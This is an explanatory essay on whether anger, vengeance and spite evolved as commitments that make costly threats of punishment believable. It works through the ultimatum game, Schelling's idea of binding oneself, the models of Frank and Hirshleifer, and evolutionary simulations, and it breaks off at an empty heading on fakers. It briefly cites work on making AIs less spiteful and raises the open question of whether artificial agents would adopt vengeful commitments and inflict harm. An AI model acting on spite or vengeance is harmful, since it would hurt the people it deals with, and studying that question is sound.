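# Anger, Vengeance and Spite as Evolved Commitments to Punish

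## Why is a threat to punish at a loss hard to believe?

Costly punishment means harming someone when the act itself leaves the punisher worse off. Examples include a union striking for months over a few cents an hour and a man risking prison to get even with someone who humiliated him. Such punishment is common and sometimes deadly. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, by McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, cites research finding that the desire for revenge helps cause 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide.

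People also threaten to punish others at a loss to themselves, usually hoping they will never have to do it. Punishment comes after the offence, too late to prevent it, and by then the threatener would do better to let the matter drop. A target who expects this can ignore the threat. The economists Thomas Schelling, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank suggested that anger and vengefulness make people carry out such threats, so that others believe them, and that these emotions may have evolved for this reason. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, shows exactly where the threat fails without these emotions, which we need to know before judging the suggestion.

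### Dividing 4 euros

The ultimatum game has two players and some money to divide. One player, the proposer, names a division, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Each player gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, but a rejection leaves both with nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment with the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Güth wanted to begin with the simplest possible model of take-it-or-leave-it offers.

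Suppose the sum is 4 euros, offers must be in whole euros, and the two strangers play once. Suppose also that both care only about their own money and that each knows this about the other.

Backward induction solves a game from its last move, assuming that each player will do what pays best. The responder moves last here, and accepts any offer of 1 euro or more because rejecting it pays nothing. An offer of 0 could go either way, since accepting and rejecting both pay nothing. The proposer can work this out, and so has no reason to offer more than 1 euro. If the responder would refuse 0, the proposer does best to offer 1 and keep 3, but if the responder would accept 0, the proposer can keep all 4.

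Now replace the responder with someone who rejects anything below 2, and let the proposer know it. The proposer is as selfish as before.

| Offer to responder | Answer of a purely selfish responder | Proposer earns | Answer of a responder who rejects anything below 2 | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | 4 or 0 | rejects | 0 |
| 1 | accepts | 3 | rejects | 0 |
| 2 | accepts | 2 | accepts | 2 |
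| 3 | accepts | 1 | accepts | 1 |
| 4 | accepts | 0 | accepts | 0 |

Even a selfish proposer now does best by offering 2 euros, because the stubborn responder would reject an offer of 1 and leave the proposer with nothing. The responder therefore gets 2 euros without rejecting any offer.

In economists' terms, it pays to be a responder who rejects low offers ex ante, before the proposer has chosen, because such a responder gets 2 euros instead of 1. But actually rejecting a low offer never pays ex post, after the proposer has chosen, because the responder loses the 1 euro on offer. The ex ante gain also exists only if the proposer knows that the responder will reject low offers. A proposer who mistakes a stubborn responder for an ordinary one offers 1 euro, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

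An ordinary responder can't make the threat believable just by announcing, "I will reject anything below 2." The announcement doesn't reduce the responder's payoff, so a selfish responder has as much reason to make it as a stubborn one. The proposer reasons backwards from the responder's final choice and expects the responder to accept an offer of one euro.

### Credible and non-credible threats

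A threat is credible if its target has reason to think the threatener will carry it out. The Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, does not by itself separate credible threats from empty ones. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) defines it as a prediction in which each player's strategy earns that player the most, given the strategies predicted for the others. A strategy here is a complete plan that specifies a response to every offer.

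If a selfish responder plans to reject any offer below 3 euros and the proposer offers 3, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. The proposer earns 1 euro and would earn nothing by offering less, while the responder earns 3 and cannot do better by changing plans. The responder's threat is empty, since it would be foolish to turn down 2 euros, but it survives because the proposer never makes that offer. Güth and Kocher point out that by the same reasoning every possible division of the money can be an equilibrium outcome.

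The German economist Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with the idea of subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point on; the 4-euro game has one for each offer. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those never reached in play. The plan to reject anything below 3 fails this test after an offer of 2, because the responder would get nothing instead of 2 euros. If players do not randomise, only the two solutions from the previous section remain. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, notes that subgame perfection and backward induction select the same solutions in finite games where players see every earlier move.

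Kamiński gives the example of a man who shows a gun in a dark street and says he will shoot himself unless a passer-by gives him $100. The man's payoff is 0 if he shoots and 1 if he does not, so he would not shoot. The passer-by should therefore refuse, for a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 from paying. Paying out of fear of the shot is also a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame perfect one.

The argument holds only if those payoffs are right, and a stranger's payoffs are hard to judge. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a similar case in which a man knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling remarks that the man is more likely to get the money "if his eyes are bloodshot". A householder who sees bloodshot eyes can no longer be sure that the man would prefer not to stab himself.

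### Schelling on binding oneself

The bloodshot eyes illustrate a more general claim, that having fewer choices can be an advantage in bargaining. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he had this idea in graduate school and then saw it confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The idea had an obvious use in the Cold War. Fontaine recounts in a history of Schelling's work that policy discussions in the mid-1950s centered on how to demonstrate the American commitment to the "free world".

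A commitment is anything that makes an agent carry out a later act it would otherwise have reason to drop. In Schelling's best-known example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. The seller would not believe him if he said $16,000 was his limit, because he would still come out $1,000 ahead at $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off. His limit is now real, and once he shows the seller the contract, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

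Schelling lists several ways the device can fail. The seller may not see the commitment, or may pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If both sides commit at the same time to incompatible prices, there is no sale. Schelling also mentions in passing that the buyer wins unless the seller "is enraged and withholds the house in sheer spite". An enraged seller cannot be pressured in this way, because the seller is no longer deciding on the basis of money.

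Some threats need no commitment. A country that would fight anyway if attacked is only informing others of its incentives when it threatens to do so. A threat that would hurt both sides is harder to believe, because the threatener has no incentive to carry it out either before or after the other side acts. The threatener still has good reason to become bound to it, since the gain comes from the threat itself and a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling concludes that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely it is to happen. This holds only if the other side believes the threat in time; otherwise, the commitment ensures that both are hurt.

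People can bind themselves to carry out a threat in several ways. Schelling mentions contracts with third parties, and agents whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bear none of the resulting losses. Reputation can also bind people. Someone who expects to make many threats may carry out this one so that people believe the next, and the later benefit then makes up for the loss. Reputation is probably the most serious rival to any emotional account, but it requires later encounters and other people who learn of the punishment, and both are missing when a responder meets a stranger once, in private.

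Schelling adds, almost as an aside, that the threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but "this option is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". In the 4-euro game, a responder offered 1 euro can give it up to deprive the proposer of 3. If seeing the proposer lose 3 euros is worth more than 1 euro to the responder, he will prefer to reject the offer even after it has been made. The desire for revenge changes the payoffs, as the bet did for the house buyer, but it involves no third party whom the proposer could bribe. Frank and Hirshleifer developed this possibility into a theory of why people have such emotions.

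Game theorists also took up the problem of commitment. The dominant approach of the 1950s, which studied what coalitions of players could secure together, had assumed that players could commit themselves. Myerson traces Selten's interest in commitment to Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprinted the essay. Selten's concept for identifying empty threats therefore owes something to Schelling's work on how to make threats believable.

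### Anger, vengeance, spite and punishment as a tool

A responder may turn down 1 euro out of anger, vengeance or spite, or as a calculated investment. The proposer loses 3 euros in each case, but the motives differ in what triggers them and what would end them.

People can feel anger without harming anyone. Philosophers class it, with hatred, as a retributive emotion. Cherry (2023) describes such emotions as motivating or accompanying a retributive wish, which is roughly the wish that a wrongdoer should suffer for the wrong. But an angry person may also want something short of suffering. McCullough and colleagues describe a theory on which anger functions to make the other person value the angry person's welfare more. If that is right, an apology or a better offer should often be enough to end the anger.

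Vengeance is harming someone because of a past wrong, as an end in itself. McCullough and colleagues quote the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who calls revenge "personal and non-instrumental". The study *Vengeance is self-focused* compared people's recollections of vengeful and angry responses. The vengeful responses more often followed offences that threatened the person's sense of self. They also involved more brooding, came later, and did less to restore the relationship. People may alter their memories when recounting them, but these findings suggest that vengeance is not just very strong anger.

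McCullough and colleagues define revenge by its function, as harm that comes from a mental system which natural selection shaped to deter others. This is consistent with calling revenge "an end in itself", which describes what the avenger wants rather than why people evolved to want it. People eat because they are hungry, and hunger evolved because those who ate survived. Similarly, an avenger may not be thinking of deterrence, yet have inherited the desire for revenge from ancestors whom it protected. The commitment theory needs some difference of this kind between motive and function, because people who punished only when they expected to benefit would not carry out a threat to punish at a loss.

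Punishment used as a tool has no such gap, because the person who uses it wants the later benefit and would skip the harm if an easier method worked. A responder who punishes for this reason rejects 1 euro only if future proposers will hear of it. McCullough and colleagues give the example of an adult who scolds a child for swearing. They also distinguish revenge from the penalties that judges and school principals impose on behalf of institutions.

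Spite is harming another at a loss to oneself, whether or not the other did wrong. A spiteful responder might reject a 3-to-1 split even if it came from a lottery and the proposer was not to blame. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello separated spite from vengeance in captive chimpanzees. The chimpanzees retaliated against another chimpanzee that had stolen their food, but did not knock food away from one merely because the outcome left them worse off. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton instead count vengefulness as a kind of spite, because they define spite as a terminal preference (one held for its own sake) for frustrating other people's preferences, at least under some conditions.

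### Two further games and two questions

Experimenters use two other games to study these motives. The impunity game has the same moves as the ultimatum game, but the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 4 gets nothing while the proposer still gets 3, so the refusal doesn't punish the proposer.

In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. If the pot doubles every contribution and four players share it equally, each euro returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so each player gains by letting the others pay.

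People in laboratory experiments turn down low offers often enough that the selfish responder in the 4-euro example cannot represent most of them well. This leaves open whether anger, vengeance and spite evolved as commitments, because they made threats to punish at a loss believable, or have some other origin. It is also an open question whether agents designed to be rational, including artificial ones, would have the same commitments, and whether they would be as willing to inflict harm.

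## How could anger make such a threat believable?

Suppose Jones has a leather briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants to steal it. If Smith does, Jones can press charges and get the briefcase back. Smith would spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so a reputation for prosecuting thieves would be no use to him. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can take the briefcase and ignore any threat to press charges.

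Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, then supposes that Jones gets angry when someone robs him, and would give up a day's earnings or even a week's to see the thief go to jail. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone. The theory explains his decision in five steps:

1. Someone commits a wrong, in this case a theft.
2. The wrong makes the victim angry.
3. Anger changes what the victim wants. Jones now wants Smith to suffer for the theft, as well as wanting his money.
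4. The victim is therefore willing to pay to punish. Going to court leaves Jones $100 worse off than dropping the matter, but he prefers it.
5. Other people foresee this and do not commit the wrong.

As with the stubborn responder in the 4-euro game, the temper backfires if Smith misjudges it: Jones then spends $300 to recover $200.

In the economic model in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower*, people become angry when they get less than they expected. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, add messages to a model in which anger depends on beliefs, and find that threats can then create credible commitments. This is plausibly because someone who demands half the money comes to expect it, and is angrier to get less. A threat that would be empty from a purely selfish responder could then be somewhat believable.

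### Hirshleifer's model

In Hirshleifer's version, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), one player moves first and cares only about material gain. The second player's feelings depend on what the first player did, such as anger after a hostile act or gratitude after a friendly one. In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), Hirshleifer calls these reactions passions and distinguishes them from affections, which are goodwill or ill will towards a particular person however that person behaves.

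Suppose Ann and Ben have 120 euros between them. Ann moves first, and can either split the money equally or take 90 and leave Ben 30. Ben can then spend 10 euros of his own to destroy 50 of Ann's. Ann cares only about money and knows what Ben is like. When Ben feels hostile to Ann, each euro she loses is worth 50 cents to him, so destroying 50 euros is worth 25 to him and he gladly pays 10 to do it.

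| Ben's feelings | Ann ends with, if she shares | Ann ends with, if she grabs | Ann's choice | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; he cares only about money | 60 | 90 | grabs | 30 |
| Constant ill will towards Ann | 10 | 40 | grabs | 20 |
| Anger only if Ann grabs | 60 | 40 | shares | 60 |

Constant ill will does Ben no good, because Ann then loses 50 euros whatever she does and may as well grab. Anger works because she can avoid it by sharing, and since she does share, Ben never has to spend the 10 euros. Constant goodwill can also fail. Hirshleifer's example is Shakespeare's King Lear, whose benevolence does not bring him cooperation.

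Ben's temper can deter Ann even if she isn't certain about it. If she thinks he will punish her with probability *p*, grabbing earns her 90 − 50*p* on average. When *p* is above 0.6, this is less than the 60 she gets from sharing. Frank similarly argues that uncertain judgments of character can be valuable, just as a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain can be valuable to someone planning a day outdoors.

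### How a feeling outweighs immediate gain

Frank treats feelings as incentives, so anger encourages revenge but does not force it. A wronged person who doesn't get even stays resentful, just as a hungry person who doesn't eat stays hungry. Jones will go to court if escaping that resentment is worth more than $100 to him, but he might well put up with it if court cost him a year's earnings.

*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes how Frank also sees emotions as countering people's tendency to give present costs and benefits more weight than later ones. Suppose punishing a cheat costs $300 now and the resulting reputation will bring in $500 over several years, but an impatient victim values that future gain at only $200. He will let the matter drop, against his long-term interest. If anger makes dropping it feel as bad as losing $150, he will punish the cheat. An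 essay on Frank in the magazine Prospect likewise describes emotions as bringing distant costs into the present.

But this argument differs from the one about Jones and Smith. Punishing benefits the impatient victim in the long run, and anger would help him do it even if nobody could see that he was angry. Evidence that anger corrects impatience is therefore not evidence that it evolved to make threats believable. Collins adds that calculation can sometimes serve the same purpose, since people in experiments adjust their behaviour to the chance of getting caught.

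Frank's first chapter opens with a case in which people lost far more than a day's pay by taking revenge. The Hatfields and the McCoys lived on the border between Kentucky and West Virginia, and by Frank's account their feud lasted more than 35 years, with each attack avenging the one before. American Heritage's *Hatfields, McCoys, and Social Change in Appalachia, 1860-1900* (2025), a review of Altina Waller's history, dates the start of the feud to the late 1870s. On New Year's night 1888, the Hatfields tried to end the feud by setting fire to the McCoys' farm and shooting the family as they ran out. They killed a son and a daughter, but the father escaped, and the surviving McCoys tried to kill as many Hatfields as they could. Either family could have stopped the violence by not avenging the latest attack.

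The feud is good evidence that the desire for revenge can override self-interest. But it fits poorly with the claim that this desire protects people, because each family had good reason to expect retaliation and attacked anyway. A defender of the theory could reply that feuds are memorable because deterrence failed, while nobody records the attacks that fear of revenge prevented. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, similarly argues that where there is no law enforcement, a thirst for vengeance may be a person's only protection against deadly raids. He thinks that honour, the desire to avenge even small insults in public, serves to advertise this thirst. This may be right, but we cannot learn from famous feuds how often revenge keeps the peace.

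### Why not just pretend to be angry?

If it helps to be vengeful and to look it, it should help even more to look vengeful without being so. A faker would frighten off enemies and, if the bluff failed, could avoid the losses that taking revenge would bring. But if fakers became common enough, people would stop taking angry faces seriously, and real anger would no longer deter anyone. Frank therefore regards as central the question of how others can recognise a person's real feelings. He credits Schelling, Hirshleifer and the economist George Akerlof with having the basic idea before him, but says none of them worked on this problem.

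Feelings show to some extent. Frank describes a political rally in Berkeley where an Irish setter walked through an excited crowd to a young man who was sitting motionless on some steps, under the influence of a drug. The dog urinated on his back, and he did nothing. Retaliating would not have helped him, since his shirt was already wet and the dog might have bitten him. But most people look as if they would react anyway, and Frank thinks this is why dogs leave them alone.

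Posture, breathing, sweating, tone of voice and tension in the face all give clues to what someone feels, and people have only limited control over them. Giving such clues can be useful. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie but is an advantage in situations that require trust. The paper models how people's tastes emerge instead of taking them as given, and the tastes that emerge help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive.

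Frank uses butterflies to explain why fakers don't take over. Monarchs taste bad, and predators have learned to avoid their wing markings. Viceroys have similar markings, so predators avoid them too, even though they taste better. If imitators could copy the markings perfectly, immediately and without using any resources, they would multiply until predators had no reason to avoid the pattern. Frank concludes that where a signal and its imitations have coexisted for a long time, perfect imitation must be slow or take a lot of resources. He expects the same of emotions, with some successful fakers always around. He thinks people who fake anger are probably easier to catch than people who fake joy.

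People still pay attention to anger, which suggests that it is hard to fake but doesn't explain why. Pinker notes that people have good reason not to control their heartbeat voluntarily, since they might forget to keep the heart pumping. He guesses that natural selection linked emotions to involuntary systems like heartbeat and sweating, so that flushing and trembling would show that an emotion was real, but he calls the theory unproven. Collins is more doubtful, because faking seems easy and many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Perhaps fakers fail mainly because people find them out later, but in that case people identify them by reputation and the emotional signal matters less. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews experiments on whether an angry face makes a doubtful threat more believable.

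### Trivers on moralistic aggression

The biologist Robert Trivers had already argued in 1971 that anger protects people who engage in reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours between individuals who need not be related. As Pinker retells it, anyone who does favours risks getting nothing back, and what Trivers called moralistic aggression guards against this. The victim sees the cheating as unjust, feels indignant, and wants to punish the cheat by ending the relationship and sometimes by hurting him. Trivers also noted that people could fake indignation to get compensation for cheating that never happened, and that others would then have reason to get better at spotting the fakes.

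Pinker counts Trivers among the people who arrived at the commitment theory independently, but Trivers's reciprocal altruism involves partners who deal with each other repeatedly. Punishing a cheat may then benefit the victim, because the cheat behaves better next time or the victim moves on to a better partner. Mankiw (2006), in *Is Anger Optimal?*, reports Pinker's related suggestion that anger leads people to play tit for tat without thinking about it, cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other player did last. Neither idea applies to Jones, who is leaving town and will never deal with Smith again, so his anger can help him only by deterring the theft.

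### What the theory predicts

If anger evolved to make threats believable, it should have the five features below. Rival theories also predict most of them.

| Feature of anger | Why a commitment would need it | Other theories that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to control | People who could switch it off would do so after the wrong, when revenge no longer pays | Anger is left over from an older fighting response |
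| It ignores present cost | Otherwise wrongdoers could protect themselves by making revenge expensive | Anger is a habit from repeated dealings, which people carry over into single encounters |
| It responds to intent | Fear of revenge prevents deliberate acts more easily than accidents | Anger protects the exchange of favours, or pushes others to treat the angry person better |
| Others can see it | A threat deters only people who know of it beforehand | Anger prepares the body to fight, or is a way of bargaining |
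| People seldom act on it when it works | Others avoid provoking them | Any successful deterrent, including a reputation that people build by calculation |

The theory differs most clearly from calculated reputation in its claim that angry people punish regardless of what they lose by it. Someone who punishes only to build a reputation has no reason to do so in secret. Pinker writes that righteous anger deters if it is "uncontrollable and unresponsive to the deterrer's costs", and he and Frank both cite the Falklands War of 1982. According to Frank, Britain could have given every islander a castle in Scotland and a generous pension for less than it spent on the conflict with Argentina, and the islands had almost no economic or strategic value. Even so, few Britons regretted fighting. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* likewise describes anger as making people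 disregard the immediate consequences of their actions.

Taken literally, the prediction is too strong. Ben will pay up to 25 euros to hurt Ann but no more, and Frank's comparison with a tax also implies a limit. Reed and DeScioli argue that emotions generally depend on what a person stands to gain or lose, so that a starving hunter, for example, feels less fear of dangerous prey. For the theory to hold, angry people need only be willing to give up more than they can expect to get back. Even if they are, the cause could be habit, since someone used to dealing with neighbours might react the same way to a stranger.

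False excuses also complicate the prediction about intent. If accidents never provoked revenge, wrongdoers would call every harm an accident, so an effective avenger should be slow to accept excuses. Rare revenge proves little by itself, because it could mean that people are not very vengeful or that their anger deters others very well.

### Losing each time and gaining overall

A 1989 review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books criticises him for sliding between calling emotional behaviour irrational and saying that it is rational to have such emotions. The two claims are easy to separate in Ben's case. Taking revenge after someone grabs loses him 10 euros, but having a temper can pay by making people grab less often. These gains and losses stay the same even if, as critics of the theory object, Ben is only doing what he prefers once he wants revenge, so nothing binds him.

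A selfish Ben gets 30 euros from every encounter, because everyone grabs. An angry Ben gets 60 when his temper deters the other person and 20 when it does not. If it deters nine people out of ten, he earns 560 euros from ten encounters, while the selfish Ben earns 300. He would earn as much as the selfish Ben even if it deterred only one in four.

That figure rises with the cost of revenge. If each act of revenge started a feud that cost Ben 270 euros, his temper would have to deter nine people out of ten for him to break even, because one feud would wipe out the gains from nine peaceful encounters.

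This comparison counts only money, not any pleasure Ben may take in seeing Ann lose 50 euros. Hirshleifer points out that an emotional player has to gain materially, and not just feel better, to survive in evolutionary competition with selfish ones. He also found that a strategy related to tit for tat loses this competition unless its followers are likely enough to recognise a selfish opponent.

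## When would natural selection favour a taste for costly punishment?

Ben benefited from his temper if it deterred more than one person in four, but it could deter only people who knew about it. If a taste for revenge evolved, it was once rare, so other people had no reason to expect it. Later, once people had learned to be wary of it, imitators could profit by pretending to be vengeful. Economists and biologists have modelled both situations, mostly with the ultimatum game. Their results depend heavily on how much people can find out about each other before they act.

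### The indirect evolutionary approach

In the simplest evolutionary models, individuals inherit a behaviour, such as accepting every offer, and the behaviours that earn most become more common. In 1992 Güth and the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a model in which individuals inherit preferences instead. They act on their preferences as best they can, their choices bring them material payoffs such as food or money, and selection acts on those payoffs. Güth later named this the indirect evolutionary approach. Wang and Wu (2026) explain in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* that a preference counts as stable if a population in which it predominates can resist invasion by other preferences.

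Any pleasure a responder takes in punishing therefore does not count towards fitness. A taste for punishing can spread only if the better offers it brings are worth more than the money turned down.

Modellers usually assume that behaviour adapts much faster than preferences do, so proposers adjust to the current responders before the mix of responders changes. This difference in speed can decide the result. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players learning a game over many rounds. Some learners tried only to raise their own payoff, while others tried to raise the pair's total and keep the two payoffs close. In one version, two selfish learners came to cooperate in only about 6 percent of runs, but a fair-minded learner usually got even a selfish partner to cooperate. When the learning rules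 themselves evolved, selfish learning did well if the rules changed about as quickly as the players' strategies. If the rules changed more slowly, other learners regularly displaced the selfish ones. These players met repeatedly, so the result isn't direct evidence about revenge between strangers, but it does suggest that a disposition has to last long enough for other people to adapt to it.

Economists have used the indirect approach to explain altruism, spite, concern for status and much else. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) note that the preferences in these models typically work as commitments, and that in nearly all the models people can observe each other's preferences at least in part. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) varied this assumption. According to Wang and Wu's summary of the findings, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can survive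 if preferences are fully visible, while self-interested behaviour becomes robust if they are hidden. A temper that nobody can see therefore has little chance of surviving. Full visibility favours no particular split of the 4 euros, because every accepted split has the same total, but it does count against frequent rejection.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, studied a game in which two players bid in turn for shares of a sum of uncertain size, and get nothing if their bids exceed it. Players who dislike unequal shares bid less, reach agreement more often and earn more than selfish players. But this result does not hold if players are even slightly unsure what type of opponent they face.

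Heller and Mohlin mention one exception, a 2013 model by Gamba in which unselfish preferences can evolve even though nobody can observe them. Players in this model may hold false beliefs about moves that nobody makes. For example, a proposer who never offers 1 euro never learns that the responder would have accepted it.

### How often must proposers recognise commitment?

The 4-euro game gives some idea of how visible a temper has to be for natural selection to favour it. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for human prehistory.

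Suppose some responders are committed to rejecting anything below 2, while the rest accept 1. When selfish proposers meet a committed responder, they recognise the commitment with probability *q* and offer 2; otherwise they offer 1, which the responder rejects. Committed responders therefore earn 2*q* on average and uncommitted ones earn 1, so committed responders do better only if *q* exceeds 1/2.

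Proposers may also mistake an uncommitted responder for a committed one. If they do this at rate *r*, an uncommitted responder earns 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. A committed responder now earns more only if *q* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. This threshold is 0.6 when *r* is 0.2 and 0.7 when *r* is 0.4.

This is a stricter requirement than beating chance, which only requires *q* to be larger than *r*. If *q* is 0.55 and *r* is 0.45, proposers can spot commitment to some extent, but the committed earn 1.10 euros and the uncommitted 1.45. So showing that people can pick out likely rejecters from photographs more often than chance is not enough to support the theory.

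The test gets easier when punishing is cheap and deterrence is worth a lot. In general, commitment pays if

(*q* − *r*) × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C*,

where *G* is what people gain when others believe they are committed, and *C* is what committed people lose when others fail to notice. In the 4-euro game both are 1 euro. Ben gains 30 euros when his temper deters someone and loses 10 when he has to take revenge, so if *r* is 0.2, he needs *q* to exceed only 0.4.

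In these calculations, proposers make a higher offer whenever a responder looks committed, but a selfish proposer should do so only if enough of the responders who look committed are. Suppose proposers cannot tell the responders in a group apart, and a share *s* of them are committed. Offering 2 earns the proposer 2 for certain. Offering 1 earns 3 from the uncommitted and nothing from the committed, or 3(1 − *s*) on average. Once more than a third of the group are committed, offering 2 to everyone pays better. The uncommitted then get the higher offer too, without ever having to reject a low one.

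The table applies this rule to proposers who are fairly good at recognising commitment, with *q* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.2.

| Committed share of all responders | Offer to those who look committed | Offer to the others | Committed earn | Uncommitted earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 1/9 and 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Above 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If fewer than one responder in nine is committed, most of those who look committed are not, and proposers do best to ignore appearances. The first few avengers then earn nothing, even though proposers could recognise them quite well. In a small population, luck might carry them past one in nine. The barrier disappears if uncommitted people never look committed (*r* = 0). Commitment stops spreading when two-thirds of responders have it, because proposers then play safe with everyone.

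### Learning from a responder's past

A proposer can recognise a committed responder by finding out what offers they have accepted before. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a small model with only two possible offers, one high and one low, both less than half. "Fair" players offer the high share and demand it, while "reasonable" players offer the low share and accept it. A third kind, who might be called soft, offer the high share but accept the low one.

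Without information about the past, the reasonable players win. Fair players can resist a few of them by rejecting their low offers. But as long as all offers are high, soft players do as well as fair ones, so the number of soft players drifts by chance. Once there are enough of them, low offers earn more than high ones and the reasonable players take over.

Suppose that people who make high offers sometimes discover that a responder is soft, and offer that responder a little less. Even a very small reduction gives fair players an advantage over soft ones and prevents the drift. The population then ends up all fair or all reasonable, depending on where it starts. If the high offer is 40 percent and soft responders get 5 percentage points less on average, the formula in the paper implies that fair players beat reasonable ones whenever they start as more than 35 percent of the population. Random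 disturbances also favour the fair outcome in the long run.

Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players, each of whom inherited a maximum offer and a minimum acceptable offer. Players played about 50 games per generation in each role and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. Proposers offered the smaller of their own maximum and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tried slightly less. When nobody heard about past deals, offers and minimums both ended up close to zero. As a larger fraction of players heard about each accepted deal, both rose to nearly half, with the minimum slightly below the offer.

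Responders thus made up for what they lost by rejecting a low offer, because other proposers then offered them more, even if the same two players never met again. But the split was fair partly because the simulated players were not allowed to demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Nowak and colleagues note that without this rule, full information shifts the advantage to responders, and proposers have to hand over almost everything. The same happens in the 4-euro game, where a responder who is known to refuse anything below 3 gets 3. Visible commitment therefore explains why responders get more than a minimal offer, but not why they would accept only half.

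The players also could not behave differently in public and in private. A player who rejected low offers only when others would hear of it would get the reputation without the losses from rejecting offers in private, and would outcompete a player with a fixed minimum. The simulations support an inherited taste for rejection only if our ancestors found it hard to tell when they were unobserved, or if some other sign exposed those who rejected low offers only in public.

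### Could rejection survive as a cheap mistake?

Other models work without recognition. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) gives the example of splitting 10 euros. A responder who refuses 1 euro loses only that euro, but a proposer who offers 1 euro to a responder who would have accepted 2 loses the 8 euros they could have kept. Selection therefore removes overly greedy proposers faster than overly stubborn responders. If mutation or careless imitation keeps producing stubborn responders, proposers do well to leave a margin of safety, and their higher offers in turn reduce what stubborn responders lose. Stubbornness never benefits the responder in these models, but it survives because the loss is so small.

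Gale, Binmore and Samuelson built such a model in 1995, with 40 units to divide and an infinitely large population. Let *y* be the share of responders with a particular minimum. It changes at the rate

(1 − δ)(π − π̄)*y* + δ(1/*n* − *y*),

where δ is the mutation rate, π is the payoff to responders with that minimum, π̄ is the average payoff and *n* is the number of possible minimums. The first term makes successful minimums more common. The second pulls every minimum towards the same share, 1/*n*, however badly it does. Rand, Tarnita, Ohtsuki and Nowak simulated a finite population in 2013, in which 100 players each played everyone else in both roles. A mutant's offer and minimum were random draws from the whole range between nothing and everything. With weak enough selection, average offers and minimums rose to the levels found in experiments.

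Akdeniz and van Veelen object that most of this rise comes from how mutation works. Mutants' offers and minimums are drawn at random from the whole range, so they average half the sum, while selection pulls both towards zero. The typical mutant is therefore more generous and more demanding than the rest of the population, which raises both averages regardless of how harmful mistakes are. When they limited mutations to changes of at most a tenth of the sum, the averages fell considerably. After a similar change, Gale's model needed far more mutation to reach the same levels. In the examples they plot, the mutation rate is 0.15 in the original model and 0.75 in their version.

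Weaker selection can still match the experimental averages. But with no selection, the averages end up at one half because that is the middle of the range, so a suitably weak force can produce any average between one half and the result under strong selection. The match is therefore weak evidence for the model, and other predictions get worse. Offers and minimums change almost independently, so the average offer is below the average minimum nearly as often as above it, whereas in cross-cultural experiments offers are related to what local responders will accept. Simulated populations also vary less internally than real ones and differ more from each other.

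Akdeniz and van Veelen's best evidence is the distribution of the minimum offers that people accept. If refusing brings no benefit, a higher minimum can only lose the responder more money, so higher minimums should be rarer and zero should be the most common. But when they pooled eight studies in which responders stated their minimum beforehand, more people had a minimum between a quarter and a half of the sum than below a quarter. They also considered whether responders might be selfish but make errors. Such responders would accept an offer of zero half the time, since they get nothing either way, but people in experiments accept it significantly less often.

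This seems a convincing case against treating rejection as a mistake that does the responder little harm. In the journal version of the paper, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023) again trace the results of Gale and Rand to biased mutation, and Akdeniz adds in a summary of it that the data do not rule out explanations based on commitment. This is only modest support for commitment, because the same is true of any theory in which rejection brings some benefit, including theories in which the benefit comes from repeated play or goes to the responder's group.

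### Fakers and the cost of deception

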